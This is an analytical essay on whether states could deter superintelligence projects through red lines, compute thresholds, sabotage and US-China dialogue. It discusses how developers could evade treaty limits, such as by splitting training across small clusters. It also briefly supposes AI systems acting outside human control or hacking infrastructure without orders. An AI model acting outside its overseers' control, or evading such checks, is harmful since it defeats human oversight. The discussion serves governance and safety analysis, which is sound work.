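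Even developers have trouble knowing when they are about to cross such a line. A model's abilities tend to improve together, so a company that sets out to build a better programming assistant will probably also improve the model's ability to find security flaws and do AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how good the next model will be at any one of these. The model may also improve after its main training, through further training or software that lets it use tools and work in steps, so a model that passed its tests could cross the line months later.

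A foreign government can test a rival's released models, but a company may not release its strongest ones. MIRI points out that spies would often report what developers believe about a model, and the developers may be wrong. CNAS, the Washington think tank that published Stokes's report, acknowledges that the arrival of artificial general intelligence may not be a distinct or observable event. It recommends that the United States track the inputs to such systems and key performance thresholds.

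A line drawn at a dangerous capability may leave no time to respond after a crossing, since a model that passes a test for dangerous cyberattack skills already has them. The declarer could leave a margin by drawing the line at a weaker level of skill, but it would then have to predict how quickly models improve from one level to the next.

### Computing power and the draft treaty

The amount of computation in a training run has the advantage that the developer can calculate it in advance. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) built a draft treaty around this measure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, and keep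 today's safe applications available.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the draft's thresholds in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform:

- Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need monitoring.
- Post-training, which means further training of an existing model, would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP.
- All training would be illegal above 10^24 FLOP.

Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty times the limit. The limit on post-training is a tenth of the general one, presumably because someone trying to cheat could start from an existing strong model.

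The treaty would also cover any cluster with the computing capacity of 16 or more H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so households would be unaffected. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. The times below assume chips running at that full speed, and real training runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

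| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 72 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The cluster threshold complements the training limit, because someone with a cluster just under the threshold would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the owner of a large datacenter could break the training limit in an afternoon. No government could notice, consult its allies and respond in that time, so the treaty depends on knowing where the chips are and how they are being used before anyone breaks the limit. MIRI would have the members track chip inventories and verify how each country uses its chips.

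The thresholds would also need regular revision. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same ability from less computation, which is why Yudkowsky wanted the cap to fall over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a harder case, in which a dangerous ability needs only a small amount of post-training on an existing model and rivals might get no warning. It adds that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, breakout time could be very short even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete those systems, and it looks difficult to verify that no country has kept a copy.

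Developers could also avoid the threshold by splitting training across small clusters. A hundred sites with 15 chips each would all fall below it, and together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight days at full speed. Linking distant chips slows them down, perhaps by a lot, but developers have been getting better at it. No single site would look suspicious, so the treaty's members would have to notice the pattern in chip purchases.

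MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that members would rely on existing state assets and legal frameworks for enforcement, as they do for arms control and nonproliferation treaties. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, was more specific about violators, discussing sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. He also acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a separate draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

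### Chip production and large datacenters

MIRI's critique of MAIM recommends drawing the line earlier still, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in large datacenters. These activities are much easier to see. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, their plants take years to build, and the machines they use come from a handful of suppliers. Satellites can photograph a large datacenter under construction and measure its heat once it is running.

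These lines also leave the most time to respond, enough for even a slow coalition. A country that starts building an illegal chip plant still has to finish it, make the chips, install them and train a model, which would probably take years. A country that already has the chips and starts building an illegal datacenter might need a year or so.

A line this early forbids many harmless activities. The same kind of chips are used to run chatbots, search for new drugs and forecast the weather, and MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

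The United States and China present a more basic problem because they already have large datacenters and many advanced chips, and so have already crossed any line drawn at having them. A declaration would have to compel each government to shut down datacenters in full view of the other. The early lines suit a third country with few chips, which could comply by not starting a buildup. This may be one reason why MIRI wants Washington and Beijing to lead the coalition and limit themselves by agreement, while MAIM, which has to work between rivals without an agreement, draws its line much later.

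### Inspection needs a threat and the threat needs inspection

Hendrycks and colleagues expected a state to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that it would not have to rely on espionage alone. MIRI objects that this is circular. The state threatens to sabotage any project that crosses the line, but without inspections it can't tell which ones have, and the other side knows this. A government can refuse inspectors and say it has nothing to hide whether or not it is hiding a recursion.

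One way to make a crossing visible is to forbid refusing inspections, since everyone can see whether the inspectors got in. MIRI considers a similar approach, threatening assets that have no clear connection with dangerous AI in order to obtain transparency. It calls this seemingly unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. The penalty could be milder than an attack, but ending chip sales, for example, would matter little to a country that makes its own chips.

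Hendrycks and Khoja think a state can already get some information about rival AI projects. Intelligence agencies spy on them as part of their ordinary work, and security at most AI laboratories is, in their view, remarkably lax. If they are right, espionage can supply enough information for the first threats, and those threats can then win inspections that supply more. This works as long as the laboratories remain easy to spy on. It would fail against a government that had moved its most important project somewhere more secure, which is the government the threat most needs to deter.

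Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that deterrence does not require precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably." Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line such as "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. But they think governments could begin with a rough line and clarify it through regular talks about how they would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, they argue, early sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

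The power grid is a weaker example than it seems. Rivals may have left it alone for other reasons, including fear of conventional retaliation. More importantly, the American government would know at once if the power went out, even though it is vague about how much damage would trigger a response. With a recursion, the declarer may be unsure both where the line is and whether the rival has done anything.

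In the earlier game, the first rival has a project worth 100 and holds back if it thinks a response is more than 40% likely. Suppose the declarer notices only half of all crossings and responds to 90% of those it notices. The probability of a response is then 45%, just enough to deter the rival. Now suppose the declarer also mistakes a fifth of harmless projects for crossings and attacks 90% of those. A rival that complies then faces an 18% chance of attack, so deterring it takes a response probability of about 51%. The rival now does better to start the project, even though the declarer is as willing to respond as before.

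False alarms also tend to outnumber correct ones when crossings are rare. Suppose two out of a hundred foreign datacenters hide a forbidden project, and an intelligence agency correctly identifies 90% of those and wrongly accuses 5% of the rest. It will raise about seven alarms, of which about five are false. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless datacenter nearly three times out of four.

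Talking could help with this, since a government that has raised an alarm can ask its rival about it before acting. The rival may lie, but if it is running a weather model, it can show evidence of that. Early sabotage seems a worse way to communicate. The target might not discover the sabotage, might blame a faulty component, or might identify the attacker and still not know which of its many projects prompted the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on the target's knowing who attacked it. That may be true when the aim is to slow a project down, but for sabotage to work as a warning, the target has to know who sent it.

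Hendrycks and Khoja would leave the line somewhat ambiguous and have governments explain the steps of their responses. Gekker and colleagues, by contrast, think the United States can signal its red lines clearly while keeping its response options and intelligence sources to itself, even in the vaguer public version of their policy. A foreign government would then know which acts to avoid, even if it didn't know how the United States would respond. Their line is easier to draw because it concerns theft and sabotage. A company whose model has been stolen or whose datacenter has been wrecked can say what happened even when it can't prove who did it.

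When a country uses a threat to stop another country's AI project, being vague about what is forbidden seems more dangerous than being vague about the response. A government can decide not to build a forbidden datacenter without knowing how it would be punished. But if it doesn't know which datacenters are forbidden, it may give up harmless ones, or build a forbidden one by mistake and face an attack it did not expect.

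### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to tell each other

The United States and China need a forum if continuing dialogue is to clarify the lines. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. China's foreign ministry confirmed the following week that there would be a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). The first session took place in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

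The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, proposed a system of warnings that week. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, one government could tell the other that it had detected an AI system acting outside anyone's control, anywhere in the world. It could also explain that one of its own autonomous systems had done something that might look like an attack. Trump and Xi agreed on the channel during Xi's state visit later in September. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the same summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

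The name of the dialogue makes it harder to draw a red line in public. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." If the term is used that way, a declaration that the United States will not tolerate a foreign superintelligence project would cover any foreign AI project, including a Chinese translation app. The declaring government would have to define its terms by computing power or by some test before the other side could know what to avoid.

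The channel could prevent some mistakes. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without orders, a prompt explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. But each government decides for itself when to send a warning, and a government secretly running a forbidden project would not report it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November, public statements had not covered who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

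Bessent's plans for the dialogue relate more directly to red lines. He said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both governments tested models the same way, they could at least mean the same thing by "dangerous capability." They would still need to say how they would respond to one, and they have not yet done so. Trump has told the leaders he was negotiating with that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a common limit unlikely for now. Both governments have confirmed a second session for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

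Trump and Xi reached one understanding that resembles a red line. Bessent said that when they met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations would count. A missile that a person approved looks the same on radar as one that a computer launched by itself.

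## Whether the response would stop an AI project

A rival may believe a threat, know where the line is and cross it anyway, because the response would only delay its project or because it considers the project worth the risk. The last four of MIRI's seven conditions address this: the declarer's capability and will, the potency of its response, and the rival's responsiveness to costs and benefits. In the earlier game, capability corresponds roughly to s and will to q, while potency depends on how G compares with sG + L. MIRI doubts that MAIM would meet these conditions, mainly because it expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it.

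### What an attack would destroy

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could easily disrupt today's AI projects. The largest datacenters are hard to hide or bury, and the best chips come through a supply chain that such a state could block for months or years. A country could protect all this, but the money and effort would come out of the race itself. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that an attacker could undermine trust in a model as well as damage hardware. If it had tampered with the training, or merely claimed to have, the owner might not dare to use the model for military purposes. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

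Delaney had earlier argued the opposite side with Peter Wildeford, another AI policy researcher, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They point out that a country can rebuild a datacenter or move the training somewhere else. Interfering with the training itself may achieve even less. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so MIRI expects them to notice the problem and go back to a copy saved before the attack. If they save a copy every day and take two weeks to notice, they lose about two weeks.

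MIRI also cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. It was one of the most successful cyberattacks of its kind, yet it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and belongs to several companies, so its owners would have a better chance of containing an attack.

In war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotage each other's projects, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them. The MIRI essay reports that espionage, cyberattacks and even airstrikes had not halted AI development in any game its author had seen, though it calls this a limited sample. The games are weak evidence of how much damage attacks would do to hardware, because the organizers decide that. They may be better evidence of how leaders would respond, since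 the players kept going after they were attacked.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, doubts that either the United States or China could do enough damage. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have fewer targets in mind, because they expect a bid for superintelligence to need an enormous amount of computing power in a few places. If they are right, an attacker could stop the bid without destroying the country's AI industry. But if the country could build superintelligence on whatever hardware survived, the attacker would have to hit the hundreds of targets Mazarr describes.

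### How long a delay has to be

Whether a delay counts as success depends on what the state that declared the response fears. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argued that a state is in danger when the gap between its AI and its rival's becomes large, however capable either system is. On this view, even stealing a rival's model counts as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. If an American company leads by six months and an attack sets it back by eight, the attack has fully succeeded because it has erased the lead.

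Yudkowsky's coalition fears the finished system no matter who builds it, so the same eight-month delay would only postpone the disaster. The coalition would have to keep attacking. If each strike sets the rival back six months, a strike every six months would stop the project from ever advancing. But holding a project still for three years would take six strikes, and if each carries the 10% chance of nuclear war used earlier, the total chance of nuclear war would be 47%.

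The target would also get harder to hit. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that an attacker might hold back the most advanced systems for a while, but that better training methods and chips would eventually let other developers reach the same level with less hardware, spread over more places. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year. Within four years, a coalition that can reliably find and destroy only sites with more than 10,000 chips could no longer be sure of stopping such a system.

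Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect security at the leading projects to improve, partly because AI systems will find and fix flaws. Cyberattack and covert sabotage would then stop working before missiles did, so a government would have to choose between the most dangerous response and none. They still think deterrence deserves study, since even a temporary delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

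Hendrycks and Khoja need sabotage only to buy time, since they see MAIM as a stopgap for some years. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much time sabotage can buy, and how much risk of war that time is worth, than about whether it can buy any.

### Datacenters under fire in the Gulf

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 provides some evidence of how attacks affect datacenters and how their owners respond. In March, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE, a $30 billion datacenter project involving OpenAI, was a potential target. The video included a map showing the site's location, which was not public, and two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. These details come from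 a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes by firing at neighbors that host American forces, and the Stargate site is close to an airbase with American troops. Because Iran was not trying to control AI, the attacks are weak evidence about whether a threat would deter a government from building a dangerous system.

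These strikes are more useful as evidence that datacenters are vulnerable. While under heavy bombardment, Iran found a site whose location its owners had kept quiet, and damaged three commercial datacenters badly enough that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. But the UAE is small and close to Iran, and datacenters deep inside the United States or China would be much harder to attack.

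The war also led the UAE to adapt its plans. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus planned for a single site of about 26 square kilometers. By September, according to the sources in The Straits Times, officials expected to spread the later phases across the country but to go ahead with the first, with some extra protection. They were also considering air defenses, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was on schedule. So far the attacks seem to have changed where and how the UAE will build, but not whether it will. Most of the changes were still only plans, and Reuters could not establish their cost or how long they would take.

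Spreading hardware out protects only some projects. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of destroying each site. A single campus then survives 20% of the time. If its owner divides it into ten equal sites, at least one survives 89% of the time, but five or more survive only about 3% of the time. Dispersal therefore helps a project that can continue with a tenth of its hardware and harms one that needs half. It also helps if the attacker can't carry out ten strikes as effectively as one.

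Some RAND researchers want the United States to adapt in a similar way on purpose. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating parts of the country's AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to gain from attacking it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that the country can avoid disaster however the race turns out. In the game, both proposals would reduce s.

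MAIM depends on s staying high, so its supporters want governments to agree not to harden their datacenters. Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation. The Gulf case makes such an agreement look harder to keep, because the UAE had a reason to protect its datacenters that had nothing to do with superintelligence. A rival that saw China building a datacenter inside a mountain could not tell whether China was planning a bid for dominance or protecting the datacenter because of what happened to Amazon.

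### Preemption in place of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and check whether MAIM has them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough of the victim's weapons survive to retaliate, and the retaliation is almost certain to be devastating. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all this in advance. They conclude that MAIM lacks a clear red line, good visibility, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules, and they regard the other three features as uncertain.

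Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on threatening preemption, disabling a project before it becomes dangerous. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The declarer acts first, so it doesn't need weapons that could survive an attack. Nor does the threat depend on attribution, because a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, which is critical of MAIM, agrees that retaliatory strikes are not MAIM's core mechanism.

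The reply answers two of the seven objections. In the game, the rival's expected loss depends on how likely an attack is and what it would do, not on who carries it out. Anonymity might even make the declarer more willing to act, because the rival would be less sure whom to punish.

But preemption makes another objection more serious, that an attack might not succeed. Nuclear retaliation can work even if most of it fails, because a country that lost nine tenths of its missiles could still destroy its attacker's cities with the rest. An attacker that destroyed nine tenths of a rival's AI hardware, however, might leave enough to finish the project. Mazarr similarly argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

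A declarer is also less willing to respond if the response might fail. In the earlier game, even the frightened declarer, which would lose 200 by responding to prevent harm of 300, responds only if the attack is more than 67% likely to succeed. A rival that thinks its project would survive half of all attacks can conclude that even a frightened declarer won't respond. MAIM's supporters can answer that the declarer would lose much less than 200 by taking the early steps of the ladder. If it would lose 30 by launching a covert cyberattack, the attack is worth trying if it has more than a 10% chance of working.

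Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the early steps carry so little risk. They note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a datacenter as outrageous, and MAIM would need both attitudes to change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to change once security officials understand what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the attitudes would have to change before a rival got close to building superintelligence.

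### Raising the price for a determined rival

Some governments might go ahead whatever the threat. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made this objection to MAIM in an earlier RAND essay. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state that halts its program ends up essentially as badly off as one that is attacked, since either way it loses the program. This is the case described earlier, in which L is zero and the rival may as well try.

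Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect a state to race regardless of the consequences if it anticipates a firm response. But they argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that did. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. By ignoring each step of the escalation ladder, it would also reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. And if others tied their threats to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival might choose a safer method.

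This last argument is the strongest, because a response too weak to stop a project can still change how the rival carries it out. Suppose a fully automated project is worth 1,000 to the rival, and a slower one supervised by people is worth 800. If the declarer threatens only the automated project, responds 90% of the time and stops the project in 30% of those cases, the automated project is worth 730 on average, so the rival does better with the supervised one. The same response would not persuade the rival to give up both. The threat has this effect only if the slower method isn't much worse for the rival and the declarer can tell the two kinds of project apart, which is hard from outside.

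The argument about costs is less convincing. A rival that spends billions protecting its project has less money for research, but the project becomes harder to inspect and stop. The Gulf case also suggests that hardening a project is poor evidence of hostile intentions.

### How large the prize is

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the stakes as almost total. MIRI argues that with stakes that high, a response that only delays the project won't seem bad enough to justify giving it up. Whoever declares the response would also have to threaten punishment by attacking targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

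James Fearon thinks the prize is smaller. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence would not free a country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. No government could test a disarming first strike in advance, and the other side could move its missiles around, add decoys and isolate its launch systems from computer networks. Even a near-perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. If he is right, the first country to build artificial general intelligence could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival and would have only limited power to bully one.

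A smaller prize should make a project easier to deter, but it also gives the declarer less reason to attack the project. In the first example from the game, halving the project's value to the rival lowers the rival's threshold from 40% to 25%. But if the harm to the frightened declarer also halves, from 300 to 150, the declarer would lose more by responding (200) than by letting the project go ahead. The rival can work this out, so it builds. On Fearon's view this matters less, since the declarer can accept the result.

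Leaders act on what they believe about the prize, however, and they may be wrong. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that stability depends more on decision-makers' expectations of AI than on what it can do. A declarer is in the worst position when its rival overestimates the prize and thinks the declarer underestimates it, because that rival wants to build and expects no response.

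Responsiveness is the last of the four conditions. MIRI thinks a cautious government might stay out even when the odds favor going ahead, because it dreads losing an enormous investment or starting a war. How much this caution helps depends on how reliable the response is. In the earlier example of a weak response, a rival that is certain of being attacked still has a 70% chance of gaining 850 and a 30% chance of losing 150. To hold back, it would have to mind losses more than thirteen times as much as equal gains. If the response worked 80% of the time, minding losses one and a half times as much as equal gains would be enough.

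MIRI also sees reasons why leaders might take more risk than usual. They may fear that a rival will succeed first, or that restraining their own companies would give up their only chance of winning. In the game, staying out has a payoff of zero. If the first rival instead loses 400 by staying out, because somebody else wins, its threshold rises from 40% to 77%. A threat therefore works much better against a government that can be confident nobody else is building.

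### The suicide region

A finance scholar, David Tan, has modeled what happens when neither side has that confidence. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, considers two countries that could each deploy an extremely powerful AI system. The country that deploys first, which he calls the leader, pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D, regardless of who deployed it. The other country, the follower, gets a share S of the value of a safe system, and Tan expects that share to be close to zero. Their average payoffs are

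leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)p), however large D is. The table uses invented numbers: an 80% chance that the system is safe, a loss of 1,000 for each country in a catastrophe, a deployment cost of 20 and nothing for the follower.

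| Value of a safe system | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Payoff if neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −204 | −200 | 0 |
| 100 | −140 | −200 | 0 |
| 300 | 20 | −200 | 0 |

When the system is worth 100, each country expects to lose 140 by leading but 200 by following, so both race even though they expect the result to harm them. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region, which in this example runs from 25 to 275. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the region would run from 25 to 525, so a greater danger would make the race irrational in more cases but wouldn't stop it in any of them. The pressure to race is stronger still if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. A country that rates its own system 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe would deploy first even if the system were worth nothing.

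Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back survives because its ability to strike second deters the other. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −200. With the same numbers, a country would strike first only for a prize above 275, and a more destructive war would raise that figure. In Tan's AI race, the follower has no second strike. If the leader's system is safe, he assumes the leader is too dominant for the follower to hit back, and if it isn't, both are already ruined. Fearon would reject the assumption of dominance, because he expects the follower's nuclear weapons to keep working.

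The result also depends on each country expecting the other to deploy if it doesn't. Tan assumes that the race is already underway and that the rival is accelerating. He notes that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon looked at an earlier stage, when countries can still choose whether to race, and found that a large enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable. If each country could count on the other to wait, it would compare −140 with 0 and stay out. The result depends just as much on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets about 48% of the value.

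Tan's model leaves out sabotage, the option MAIM would add. A country that expects its rival to deploy could try to disable the rival's project and then refrain from deploying itself. If the attempt brings a loss of 20 and succeeds half the time, the country loses 120 on average, compared with 140 from racing. With these numbers, sabotage is better than racing if it is more than 40% likely to work. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, that threshold would fall to 20%, so the size of the danger affects the decision again. But if sabotage brought a loss of 200, because it might start a wider war, racing would be better even if sabotage always worked.

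### A rough estimate

Delaney treats MAIM as a forecast and estimates its probability, using the example of China trying to stop an American project. He gives a 70% chance that Chinese leaders will expect to lose nearly all their power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that they will attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

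These are one researcher's guesses. Raising each number by ten points changes the answer to 39%, and lowering each by ten changes it to 15%. Delaney's 25% is also the chance of a slowdown that might last only six months, much less than the permanent stop Yudkowsky wants.

Together, the first two guesses imply a 42% chance of a serious attack, which is an estimate of q. In the earlier game, if the attack always stopped the project, a 42% chance would be just enough to deter a rival whose project was worth 100, but deterring a rival whose project was worth 1,000 would take an 87% chance. Delaney also doesn't assume that the attack would stop the project.

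## Assurance, provocation and counter-threats

A rival may believe the response will come and will work, and still refuse to stop. It may expect to suffer whether or not it complies, or its leaders may find giving way too humiliating. It may also make its own threat and hope the declarer backs down first.

### What a rival gains by stopping

Schelling pointed out that a man who says "one more step and I shoot" must also imply that he won't shoot if the other person stops. In the earlier game, a declarer weakened its own threat when it sometimes attacked rivals that had complied. Making new demands after a rival complies can also weaken the threat. A government that closes an AI project this year may fear that next year it will have to hand over its chip plants.

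*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) uses the fear of further demands to explain why powerful states often fail to compel much weaker ones. In its model, a state that gives in acquires a reputation for giving in, which invites more demands. A challenger that knows how much the target fears this can ask for less or offer something in return. If the challenger underestimates the fear, it asks for too much, and the target may fight a war it expects to lose. Sechser's example is Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union demanded land near Leningrad and offered a larger area elsewhere, but the Finns refused, and the Red Army invaded that November.

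The first rival in the earlier game has a project worth 100, and if there is a response, it loses the project and a further 150. If it puts q at 0.9, it expects to lose 125 by building. Suppose it also thinks there is a 70% chance that complying would lead to further demands, which would lose it 200. It then expects to lose 140 by complying, so it builds. Even if the response were certain, the rival would build whenever it thought further demands were more than 75% likely.

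Military power can make this worse. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that a stronger challenger makes more believable threats but less believable promises, because it can more easily make further demands. Suppose a weak coalition is 60% likely to respond, and the rival thinks it is 20% likely to make further demands. The rival expects to lose 50 by starting and 40 by complying, so it complies. With a stronger coalition, these probabilities rise to 90% and 70%, the figures above, and the rival defies it.

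Cebul and colleagues tested the argument on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Everyone read a story set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier, fictional agreement to divide some other islands with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

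Respondents then took the role of policy advisers and judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused and if it agreed. On a five-point scale, Chinese military superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more credible and the assurance about 0.2 points less credible. A record of restraint toward Vietnam made the assurance about 0.34 points more credible and respondents about 13% less willing to resist, but had no measurable effect on the threat's credibility.

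In this experiment, power still helped China overall because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues note that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat more credible. Where a threat is already highly credible, more power might mostly weaken the assurance. They suspect this is why the United States so often fails to coerce weaker countries. The effects were modest and the respondents were ordinary citizens, but the result suggests that a coalition can reassure a rival without looking less determined.

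A real government would have worse precedents to consider. Before dismantling Libya's nuclear program in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi obtained assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military campaign against him, which Cebul and colleagues say arguably broke the promise.

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, modeled states that can make both threats and assurances. In the model, threats are useful in most disputes, because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a state can use a threat to get a better one. Assurances become necessary when the two sides would otherwise fight, either because they place little value on compromise outcomes or because power is shifting from one to the other.

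An AI race may have both features. If the winner takes nearly everything, as in Tan's model, there is little to divide. And if one country halts while the other continues, the halted country gets weaker every month. Suppose it could expect 40 from a confrontation today, and its rival offers a settlement worth 50 in return for halting. Two years later, the rival could cut the settlement to 15, and the halted country could not stop it. Halting is the better choice only if the country is more than 71% confident the rival will keep its word.

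Kydd and McManus also consider false assurances, with the Sudetenland crisis as one of their cases. In September 1938 Hitler called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe, and six months later he occupied the rest of the Czech lands. To protect itself from a false promise, a government has to consider what the other side could do later as well as what it says now.

### Halting while a rival continues

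Under Yudkowsky's ban, every member would halt, so complying would not shift power much between members. MAIM gives weaker assurance because Washington could threaten a Chinese intelligence recursion while American companies kept improving their own systems by methods just short of what would trigger a response. Beijing could make the same threat, but if it doubted that its threat would restrain Washington, it would have little reason to stop its own work.

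Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that coercion sometimes fails because the demand is so severe that conceding would endanger the target's survival. A demand to stop an AI project isn't obviously that severe. But Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country gained a strategic monopoly, other countries would survive only if it let them. A leader who accepts that argument and expects the other side to carry on may regard halting as a risk to his country's existence. The belief that is supposed to make him fear a rival's project therefore also gives him a reason to continue his own.

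An official in Beijing could find support for this fear in what American companies publish. Anthropic has written that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI. It wants these governments to close gaps in export controls and stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. It also says the lead would help it work with Chinese experts on AI safety, but the official would probably pay more attention to the lead.

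A foreign official might not regard an AI company's declaration as only that company's opinion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory now called Google DeepMind that played the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, although DeepMind belonged to a private company.

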